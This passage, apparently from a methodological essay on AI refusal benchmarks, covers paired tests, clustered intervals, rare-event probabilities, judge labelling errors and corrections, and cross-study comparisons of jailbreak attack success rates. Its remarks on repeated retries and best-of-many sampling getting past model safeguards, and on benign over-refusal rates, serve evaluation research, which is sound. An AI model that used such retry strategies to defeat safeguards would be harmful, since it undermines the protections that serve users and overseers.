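The interval of 30 to 59 is the appropriate one for prompts like those in the test. The interval of 35 to 51 would be appropriate only if Weidener and colleagues had tested about 235 separate prompts, which they didn't.

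For the borderline prompts, the conclusion depends on the unit of analysis. Treating responses as independent gives a rise of 4.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.0 that just excludes zero. But only two borderline prompts changed to refusal. With prompts as the unit, the rise is 4.3 points, and the interval from −1.6 to 10.1 includes zero (computed). The release still affected benign prompts more than borderline ones in percentage points, by about 40 points with an interval from 25 to 56.

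McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes/no outcomes. It uses only the pairs that disagree. If b prompts changed to refusal and c changed back, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the new version refuses seven prompts that the old one answered, and answers one that the old one refused. Then χ² is 36/8 = 4.5, with a p-value of 0.034. With so few changes, an exact calculation is better. If the release had no effect, each of the eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one would be 18/256, or 0.070. The result is not quite significant at the 5% level, and the χ² formula overstated the evidence.

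In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) applied the exact test to 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. There was one response per prompt in each language, so each pair comes from a different prompt, as the test requires. The model Aya-23-8B refused 82 prompts only in English and 4 only in Somali, a gap of 78 percentage points with an interval from 68 to 87. Most of its Somali responses were off-topic or garbled, so the gap doesn't measure how much more often it gave harmful help in Somali.

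The 703 pairs that Weidener and colleagues formed from same-numbered tries don't meet this requirement, because five pairs from one prompt are not independent. The third try by one version also has no real connection with the third try by the other. With 112 changes to refusal and one change back, their test gives a χ² of 107 after a continuity correction. When each prompt is instead scored by majority vote, 23 prompts change to refusal and none change back. That gives an exact p-value of about one in four million (computed), so the overall result is not in doubt.

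For smaller changes, the choice between counting pairs and counting prompts can decide whether the result is statistically significant. The two borderline prompts contributed about ten changed pairs. Ten changes in one direction and none in the other would give a p-value of 0.002, but counting each prompt once leaves only two changes, which would give 0.5 (computed).

### One odds ratio with two intervals

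RefusalBench also shows what happens when responses share a model as well as a prompt. Weidener and colleagues fitted the regression behind their provider odds ratio to 12,684 responses from 18 models, four of them Anthropic's. They then calculated its interval in two ways:

| Responses clustered by | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 21.03 | 14.6 to 30.3 |
| Model | 21.03 | 5.7 to 77.6 |

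The standard error in log-odds is 0.19 with clustering by prompt and 0.67 with clustering by model (computed). Models differ from each other more than prompts do, with a variance of 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts in a mixed model of the same data.

The narrower interval treats the 18 models as fixed and allows for a different set of prompts. It supports the claim that, on new prompts of this kind, the odds of refusal for Anthropic's four models would be roughly 15 to 30 times those for the other 14, with task and tier held constant. A laboratory choosing among these models in May 2026 could reasonably use this interval.

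The wider interval accounts for how the result might vary if a different set of models were tested, so it suits broader claims, such as how Anthropic's models compare with other companies' models in general. Weidener and colleagues call it "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question", and they are right for these broader claims.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow for that claim. Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters, and one side of this comparison has four. Three of those are successive versions of Opus, two of which behaved almost identically, so the four clusters are not independent evidence about the company. Anthropic's next model could also follow a different policy, and no sample of past models can rule that out.

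### Rates of 0% and 100%

The usual 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down at 0% and 100%, where p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width. Resampling doesn't help. Dahir found that two models refused all 100 English prompts, so every resample also gave 100%. Dahir and Weidener and colleagues both used the Wilson interval, which for k refusals in n responses is

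( k + z²/2 ± z · √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. For a perfect score the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84).

The result depends on what counts as n. The table gives the lower limits for the two sets on which both Opus versions always refused, the dual-use tier and the 15 plainly harmful control prompts (the last column is computed):

| Prompts | Lower limit, counting responses | Lower limit, counting prompts |
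|---|---|---|
| Dual-use tier | 98.4% (235 responses) | 92.4% (47 prompts) |
| Harmful control set | 95.1% (75 responses) | 79.6% (15 prompts) |

Weidener and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of such harmful prompts. Each Opus version's perfect score can't establish that it meets this standard for harmful prompts in general, because the 75 responses came from only 15 prompts. A perfect score on 75 independent responses would support that conclusion. But if a model either always or never refuses a given prompt, one that refuses only 85% of harmful prompts would still have a 9% chance of a perfect score on 15 of them (computed).

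If an event never occurs in n independent trials, an approximate 95% upper limit for its probability is 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the probability is p, the chance of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Seeing no harmful completions on 47 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 6%, and showing that a rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent trials with no events. The Wilson limit is slightly higher because it belongs to a two-sided interval.

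Evaluations of complex tasks often have only a handful of results because a single run can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical Bayesian models for such data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results. A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing them. A hierarchical model treats the tasks' rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates along with the rates. This produces partial pooling, which moves extreme rates based on little data towards the common average but hardly changes rates based on plenty of data.

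RefusalBench has only three benign prompts on stability optimisation, and Anthropic's models refused all of them on every try. Those models' average refusal rate on benign prompts was 43.8%. If this average is given the weight of two extra prompts, the estimate for stability optimisation becomes (3 + 2 × 0.438) / 5, or 78%, instead of 100% (computed). In a real hierarchical model, the weight would depend on how much the tasks differ.

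A Bayesian analysis can also directly give the probability that a refusal rate is above a threshold. With a flat prior, which treats all refusal rates as equally plausible, 15 refusals on 15 prompts imply a 56% probability that the rate on such prompts is above 95% (computed). That describes the evidence better than "passed". A different prior would give a different probability, and with so few prompts the difference could be large. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has to choose the prior, but they consider it an advantage that the assumption is explicit.

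A flowchart in the paper indicates that deterministic outputs need no statistics, which is correct only for claims about the prompts in the test. A model that always gives the same answer to each prompt can still do better or worse on a different set of prompts.

### Coefficients with no finite value

When an outcome always or never occurs in some category, a logistic regression may have no finite estimate for that category's coefficient, a problem called separation. If a model never refuses prompts in a category, a coefficient of −10 fits better than −5, and −20 fits better still, so no finite value fits best. Software stops searching when the improvement in fit falls below a set threshold, and reports whatever number it has reached.

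In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied whether models refuse harmless labelling tasks when the prompt asks how someone such as a Muslim or a transgender woman would label a text. They tested 16 open models on about 127,000 prompts each. In their logistic regression, with Llama2-13B as the reference, two Qwen2.5 models both have a coefficient of −19.34. The next lowest is −9.32, for a model that refused 0.1% of the time on one task and never on the others.

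Taken literally, a coefficient of −19.34 means that the odds of refusal are about 250 million times lower than for Llama2-13B (computed), a difference too large for any test of 127,000 prompts to show. The paper describes the regression as regularised, meaning that it penalises large coefficients, so the exact figure may depend on the strength of the penalty as well as the point where the software stopped. Either way, the size of the coefficient does not measure how much less likely Qwen is to refuse.

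The two coefficients are also the only model coefficients that the paper doesn't mark as statistically significant, although these two models differ the most from Llama2-13B. This happens because the usual significance test divides a coefficient by its standard error, which under separation grows even faster than the coefficient. As a result, the largest effects in a table can appear the least certain.

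The result for the smaller Qwen2.5 model is doubtful. The paper's table of refusal rates lists no refusals for the larger Qwen2.5 model, but it lists a rate of 0.19% on one task for the smaller one, which would be about 90 refusals. If that rate is right, the smaller model's coefficient should be finite and near −8.6, the value for Gemma-2B, which refused about as often. Either the rate or the coefficient is probably a mistake.

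In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues omit the odds ratio for stability optimisation because separation makes it impossible to estimate. Their provider regression has a milder form of this problem. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt, but the odds ratio of 21.03 is still finite because the regression has no separate coefficient for Anthropic's models on dual-use prompts. Excluding the dual-use responses lowers the odds ratio to 12.91.

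An analyst who needs a finite estimate can use a method that the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993. It adds a term to the likelihood that penalises extreme coefficients:

penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ · log |I|

Here |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients and shrinks towards zero as a coefficient goes to infinity. When two rates are compared, the effect is the same as adding half a response to each of the four counts. Anthropic's models refused 60 of 60 responses on stability optimisation and 10 of 99 on structure prediction. The odds ratio becomes (60.5 / 0.5) / (10.5 / 89.5), or about 1,030, with an interval from roughly 60 to 18,000 even if all the responses are independent (computed). The lower limit is informative, but the estimate depends mostly on the added half.

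A prior on the coefficients works similarly. If values larger than about 5 in magnitude are implausible under the prior, the model will never produce an estimate of −19.34. But readers learn most from the counts, such as "60 of 60, compared with 10 of 99", which need no correction.

### A rare event over many attempts

A low harmful-completion rate may still mean that harm is almost certain if a model gets enough requests. With probability p per attempt and k independent attempts, the chance of at least one event is

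1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows the effect of halving a rate of 1% (all computed):

| Attempts | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% |

The expected number of events halves in every row, for instance from ten to five in 1,000 attempts. If each harmful completion does separate damage, as with insults to users, the change has halved the harm. If a single completion is enough, as with dangerous instructions that people can copy, the change makes little difference once there are a thousand attempts. At any scale, it still tends to delay the first harmful completion, because the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one doubles from 69 to 138.

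The formula assumes that every attempt has the same probability, and prompts differ. Suppose that 10% of prompts produce a harmful completion one time in ten, and the rest never do. The average rate is 1%. Two changes could each halve it. One halves the rate on every vulnerable prompt, and the other makes half of the vulnerable prompts completely safe. The chances of at least one harmful completion are then as follows (all computed):

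| | Before | Rate halved on vulnerable prompts | Half of vulnerable prompts made safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tries at one random prompt | 10.0% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| One try at each of 100 random prompts | 63% | 39% | 39% |

Repeating a single prompt is less dangerous than the formula predicts from the average rate, because most prompts never fail. But somebody who uses a vulnerable prompt is almost certain to succeed within a hundred tries, and halving the failure rate on that prompt hardly changes this. An evaluator who reports only the average rate can't distinguish the two changes. A test with five tries per prompt would also miss most rare failures, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of failing at least once in five tries.

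Refusals accumulate in the same way. Weidener and colleagues point out that when an automated research pipeline calls a model at every step, one refusal can stop the whole pipeline. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of refusal, 41% of pipelines would stop (computed). If the model instead refused the same 10% of projects at every step, only 10% would stop.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

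A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. Weidener and colleagues compared benign refusal rates between American and Asian models and found no significant difference (p = 0.39). They measured the difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where either extreme means that every model in one group refuses more than every model in the other. The estimate was −0.10, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with a substantial difference in either direction.

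The body of the paper reports a failure to detect an effect rather than a confirmed absence. The abstract is less careful, stating that "Jurisdiction does not predict refusal in this snapshot". A comparison of ten American models with six Asian ones could not support so firm a statement.

To claim that a change made no practical difference, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. By convention this is a 90% interval, which amounts to testing each side of the margin at the 5% level. If the sample is too small, the interval will be too wide to pass. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, is more likely to find "no significant difference" when the sample is small.

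Checking whether two versions' intervals overlap can't replace calculating an interval for the difference, although Luettgau and colleagues accept full overlap as support for equivalence. If two versions each refuse five of ten prompts, both intervals run from 24% to 76%. The interval for the difference extends about 44 percentage points on either side of zero (computed).

Before trusting a test to compare models, Kaplan uses it to compare two independent samples from the same model. Any difference between those samples is noise, so its size shows how much apparent change between models could also be noise. Kaplan also asks how large a change could go undetected when an evaluation finds "no change", such as a rise in misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, an evaluator would need about 4,000 separate questions for each version, with one answer per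 question (computed).

By majority vote, none of the 141 prompts changed in either direction between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% on the share of similar prompts that changed, so an evaluator who had set a margin of 3 points could call the two versions equivalent on this mix of prompts. For the 47 benign prompts alone, the limit is about 6%, which is too high to support the same claim. Lowering it to 1% would require 300 benign prompts with no changes.

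## Errors in labelling refusals and harmful completions

Sampling error shrinks as an evaluator collects more responses, but labelling error doesn't. A judge that mistakes 3% of harmless answers for harmful ones will do so at about the same rate in a million responses as in a thousand. How much this distorts a comparison of two versions of a model depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on both.

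### How a response gets its label

The cheapest way to label responses is with a keyword rule. For the 15 plainly harmful control prompts in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues used a program that scans the first 600 characters of a response for strong refusal phrases and counts an empty response as a refusal. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each response a score, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as a yes. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the prompt, the response and written instructions, then returns a label. The main RefusalBench test used three model judges.

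Two figures describe how well any of these methods works:

- Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals.
- Specificity is the share of all other responses that the judge labels as something else.

For harmful completions the definitions are the same, with "harmful completion" in place of "refusal".

Weidener and colleagues compared their keyword rule with the model judges on 150 prompts from the main test. The two methods agreed on 146, and in the other four the judges labelled the response a hedged refusal but the rule did not. The published agreement statistic implies that the judges labelled either 54 or 100 responses as refusals, so the rule had a sensitivity of 93% or 96% and a specificity of 100% (computed). These figures assume that the judges were right, which only a comparison with human labels could establish.

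Agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks. The three each gave a different label to 257 of 12,684 responses. Weidener and colleagues report that 256 of these ended up with a refusal or non-response label, and conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. But their rule in these cases is to record the most restrictive label. Only two of the five labels are forms of compliance, so three different labels always include at least one refusal or non-response label. The rule would therefore have produced this result even if two of the three judges had labelled every one of these responses as compliance. The disputed responses are only 2% of the total, so they can't have moved the overall refusal rate by more than two percentage points.

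### The same errors on both versions

A judge labels some true refusals correctly and some other responses wrongly, and both groups end up in the observed rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives the form in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

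If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the last term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one observed rate from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is again Youden's J, here applied to the judge. If the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, J is 0.92, so the measured difference in percentage points is only 8% smaller than the true difference.

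Labelling errors can distort ratios much more. Suppose a safeguard halves the true harmful-completion rate from 2% to 1%. With the same judge, the observed rate falls from 4.8% to 3.9%, a drop of only about a fifth. At a true rate of 2%, about six in ten flagged responses are false alarms, which the safeguard does not affect (computed).

For rare outcomes, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Each row below shows the same true fall from 2% to 1% (all computed):

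| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 11.7% → 10.9% | 7% |
| 95% | 97% | 4.8% → 3.9% | 19% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 1.7% → 0.9% | 47% |

The judge in the last row misses one in five harmful completions, but its answer is still nearly right because it labels almost no harmless completions as harmful.

Labelling errors can also create an interaction in log-odds where none exists. Suppose a new version multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.02 on every kind of prompt. The judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would give an observed odds ratio of 1.25 on prompts where the true rate rises from 1% to 2%, and 1.91 on prompts where it rises from 30% to 46%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the change had a weaker effect on prompts that the model rarely refuses. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, because the judge's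 errors shrink all of them by the same factor.

### Errors that change with the model

Retraining often changes how a model writes, which may make its refusals harder for a judge to recognise. Suppose the old version refuses with a stock apology and the new one politely changes the subject, but both have a true refusal rate of 30%. If the judge's sensitivity drops from 95% to 80% and its specificity stays at 97%, the observed rate falls from 30.6% to 26.1%. This fall of 4.5 points, or 15% of the true rate, comes entirely from the judge's lower sensitivity.

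A similar error occurred in the side experiment in which Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt. They had to replace two of the three judges from the main test. One of the replacements, Palmyra X5 from the company Writer, gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the responses it judged, compared with 17% and 11% for the other two judges. The researchers read the affected responses and found long technical answers that Palmyra X5 had failed to classify.

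DeepSeek R1 wrote its longest reasoning when it had no system prompt, and Palmyra failed most often when labelling those responses. When the researchers counted non-responsive answers as refusals, R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of the time without a system prompt and only 77.2% of the time with a strict prompt telling it to decline anything doubtful. Once they stopped counting non-responsive answers, the refusal rate was 15.0% without a system prompt and 31.1% with the strict one, so the strict prompt had roughly doubled refusals.

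Anyone who saw R1's reversed result would probably check the labels, but an error of 4.5 points in a plausible direction could easily go unnoticed. The easiest safeguard is to have a person read a random sample of responses from each version, without knowing which version produced them or how the judge labelled them.

### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease:

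true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed 4.84% becomes (0.0484 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.92, which is 2%.

The formula can give a negative rate if the observed rate is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find matching comments in reviews of scientific papers, set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, the false-alarm rate implied by the model's specificity of 96.8%. This is a serious limitation for rare harms, whose true rates may be well under 1%. The correction also fails when the judge finds nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the specificity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, the judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

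In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² · q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n test responses, t is the corrected rate, q1 is the sensitivity, and q0 is the specificity. People have labelled m1 responses that truly have the outcome and m0 that don't.

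Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity labels 10,000 independent responses, and the evaluator estimated those rates from 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses labelled by people. If the corrected harmful-completion rate is 2%, its margin of error is plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. Without uncertainty about the judge's error rates, the margin would be less than half a point. Nearly all the difference comes from uncertainty about the specificity, and reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,600 labelled harmless responses. If people instead labelled 1,600 randomly chosen responses and the evaluator used only those labels, the margin would be 0.7 points (computed).

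Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, a corrected judge can't beat the same number of human labels at any true rate (computed from their formula). The threshold is much higher for rare outcomes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

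A judge is more useful for estimating a difference as long as its error rates are the same on both versions. The unknown specificity then cancels, and the evaluator only has to divide the observed difference by 0.92. For the fall from 2% to 1%, with 10,000 responses per version, the corrected difference is one point, with a margin of about 0.6 points (computed, treating the factor as known). Labelling one set of responses by hand and using it for every model relies on the judge's error rates being the same for all of them.

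Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly that can go. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers, so he could check every estimate against the truth. On biology questions, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, but had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's. The results were as follows:

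| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared set of human labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse because it divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the models. Judging refusals is usually easier than judging biology answers, so errors this large should be uncommon. But the correction also increased the error on mathematics questions, where the judge was better. The models were practically tied on those questions, yet the correction changed the raw gap from −4.6 points to −8.9.

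Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate without needing its sensitivity or specificity. In the basic form, the evaluator takes the judge's rate over all responses and adds the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) in a hand-labelled sample. If the judge's rate is 4.8% overall, and in the sample it is 3 points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 1.8%. A version called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are poor. PPI++ was the most reliable of the methods Fiedler tried, although even its interval did not contain the true value in the biology example.

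Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the outcome is more common in the hand-labelled set than in the test, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Their argument assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, and this assumption fails when two models write differently. When comparing two versions, it is therefore safer to draw a random sample of responses from each, have people label both samples, and correct each rate separately. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the difference between the two values of J with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the same correction can't be used for both models. The judge's errors may still differ between the models even if the interval includes zero.

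When human labels are scarce, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. It lowered mean squared error modestly, by up to about 9% relative to comparable methods. The reduction reached about 30% when the error rates could also vary with the judge's confidence in its labels.

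Any of these intervals should also account for shared prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did the equivalent by resampling whole papers and redrawing the judge's error rates for each resample.

### Where to draw the line

All these corrections treat human labels as correct, so people first have to agree on what counts as a refusal. RefusalBench has five response levels: full compliance, partial compliance (an answer that leaves out substantial parts and says so or adds caveats), indirect refusal (a deflection or an answer to a different or narrower task), direct refusal, and non-responsive.

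Weidener and colleagues define their main refusal measure in three ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers. The results count direct and indirect refusals, which is the strict definition behind the Opus rates. A supplement says that the main test counted all three. The table shows how much the choice matters, together with a lenient definition that adds partial compliance. The last three columns are for dual-use prompts (most figures computed from the published shares):

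| Counted as a refusal | All models, all prompts | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, non-responsive | 30.4% | 31.0% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| Direct, indirect (strict) | 30.2% | 42.1% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Direct, indirect, non-responsive | 31.5% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 4.7% |
| All of these and partial compliance | 47.3% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 40.9% |

The first three definitions give nearly the same overall rate, which may be why nobody noticed the inconsistency, but Gemini's rate doubles between the first and the third. How partial compliance is counted makes the largest difference. Gemini refuses 17% of dual-use requests by the strict definition but fully complies with only 16%.

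The paper reports that strict and lenient rates rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997. On the dual-use prompts alone, the correlation is about 0.90, and DeepSeek R1 moves from last place to eleventh of 19 (computed). The Opus versions' rates on those prompts are the same either way, because all their responses were direct refusals.

A single yes/no line is enough when only one boundary matters, such as whether a response gives usable instructions for a weapon. An ordinal analysis, which uses the order of the levels, is better when a change moves responses between several levels or when people could reasonably draw the line in different places. The usual tool is the proportional-odds model:

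logit(probability of level k or stricter) = a_k + b·change

Each cut-off k has its own intercept, but the coefficient b is the same for all of them. This model uses more of the data than a yes/no regression and doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of a single cut-off. Non-responsive answers have no natural place in the order, so an analyst should report them separately.

The single coefficient can mislead if a change moves responses towards the middle. Suppose full compliance falls from 60% to 40%, partial compliance rises from 10% to 45%, and refusals fall from 30% to 15%. The odds ratio is 0.41 for refusal but 2.25 for anything short of full compliance (computed), so the change can be described by the three pairs of percentages but not by a single coefficient.

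Developers can cause this kind of shift by training a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of declining. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 harmful requests, the old version refuses 950 and gives harmful content in 50. The new version refuses 400, gives a safe partial answer to 570 and gives harmful content in 30. The refusal rate falls from 95% to 40%, while the harmful-completion rate falls from 5% to 3%. After such training, the refusal rate mostly measures how the model declines, and an evaluator needs the harmful-completion rate to judge safety.

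Labelling an answer as partial compliance doesn't show whether it was safe. In RefusalBench, nine models refused less than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10% of them. Weidener and colleagues say these partial answers could be anything from a "full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer" to a pointer to harmless information. Only 32% of the 540 answers had a reason label related to safety. Someone with the right expertise would have to read the answers to find out how many were dangerous.

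### The model or a filter

Correctly labelling a response as a refusal doesn't identify what produced the refusal. Weidener and colleagues interpret their odds ratio for Anthropic's models as an effect of the whole access path, which includes the model and any filter before or after it. Part of their evidence is that nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason label, "safety policy".

According to their methods, the researchers recorded content-filter notices from Amazon's cloud service as direct refusals with the reason "safety policy" and didn't send them to the judges. If they treated notices from Anthropic's own API the same way, the shared label partly reflects this coding rule.

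The notices are better evidence of a filter. Every refusal by an Anthropic model on the control set was a content-filter notice, as were the overwhelming majority in the system-prompt experiment. Stock notices are hard to misread, so labelling error is probably small for these models.

The researchers also note that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in that experiment, whatever the system prompt said. They take this as a sign of a filter that works independently of the system prompt, but the refusal rate could also be 100% if the model itself were refusing. On benign prompts, however, Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 42% with the original system prompt to 62% with one that vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher. This suggests that part of the system responded to the wording, though with only 12 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

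A biologist who uses the API gets the same refusals either way, but anyone studying training needs to separate the two sources. If a filter blocks a share f of requests and the model refuses a share m of the rest, then

total refusal rate = f + (1 − f) × m

If a filter blocks 70% of requests (f) and the model refuses 20% of the rest (m), the total refusal rate is 76%. Retraining that halves m lowers the total only to 73%. An evaluator who saw only the totals would conclude that the retraining had done little. Where the API marks filtered responses, the evaluator can avoid this mistake by reporting f and m separately.

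### Comparing harmful-completion rates between studies

Differences in prompts, sampling and judges add up when someone compares rates from separate studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack method works better, rest on such comparisons. The paper examines attack success rates, which are harmful-completion rates for prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It argues that a comparison is meaningful only if the estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

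Published comparisons often fail the first condition because they count attempts differently. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. It drew 392 responses to each prompt for its own method and judged the most promising one, but drew only one response per prompt for the rival. A prompt that yields harmful content once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and counted a prompt as a success if any response was harmful. Their success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that the source study reported for its best attack, though the two studies used different judges.

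The prompts themselves may not ask for anything harmful. The same 160 prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

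A shared judge can make equally safe systems look different, even with the same prompts and the same number of tries. In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem. Real judges' errors also vary between systems. Researchers in another study noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

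Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their conditions to tests that only look for examples of dangerous behaviour, since one real example is informative however the testers found it. The first condition is easy to meet when one evaluator tests two versions with the same prompts, settings and number of tries. The second still requires evidence of the judge's performance, which they recommend reporting separately for each system. The only dependable way to compare rates from different studies is usually to rerun both models under one protocol, because papers rarely publish enough detail for a reader to adjust the figures.
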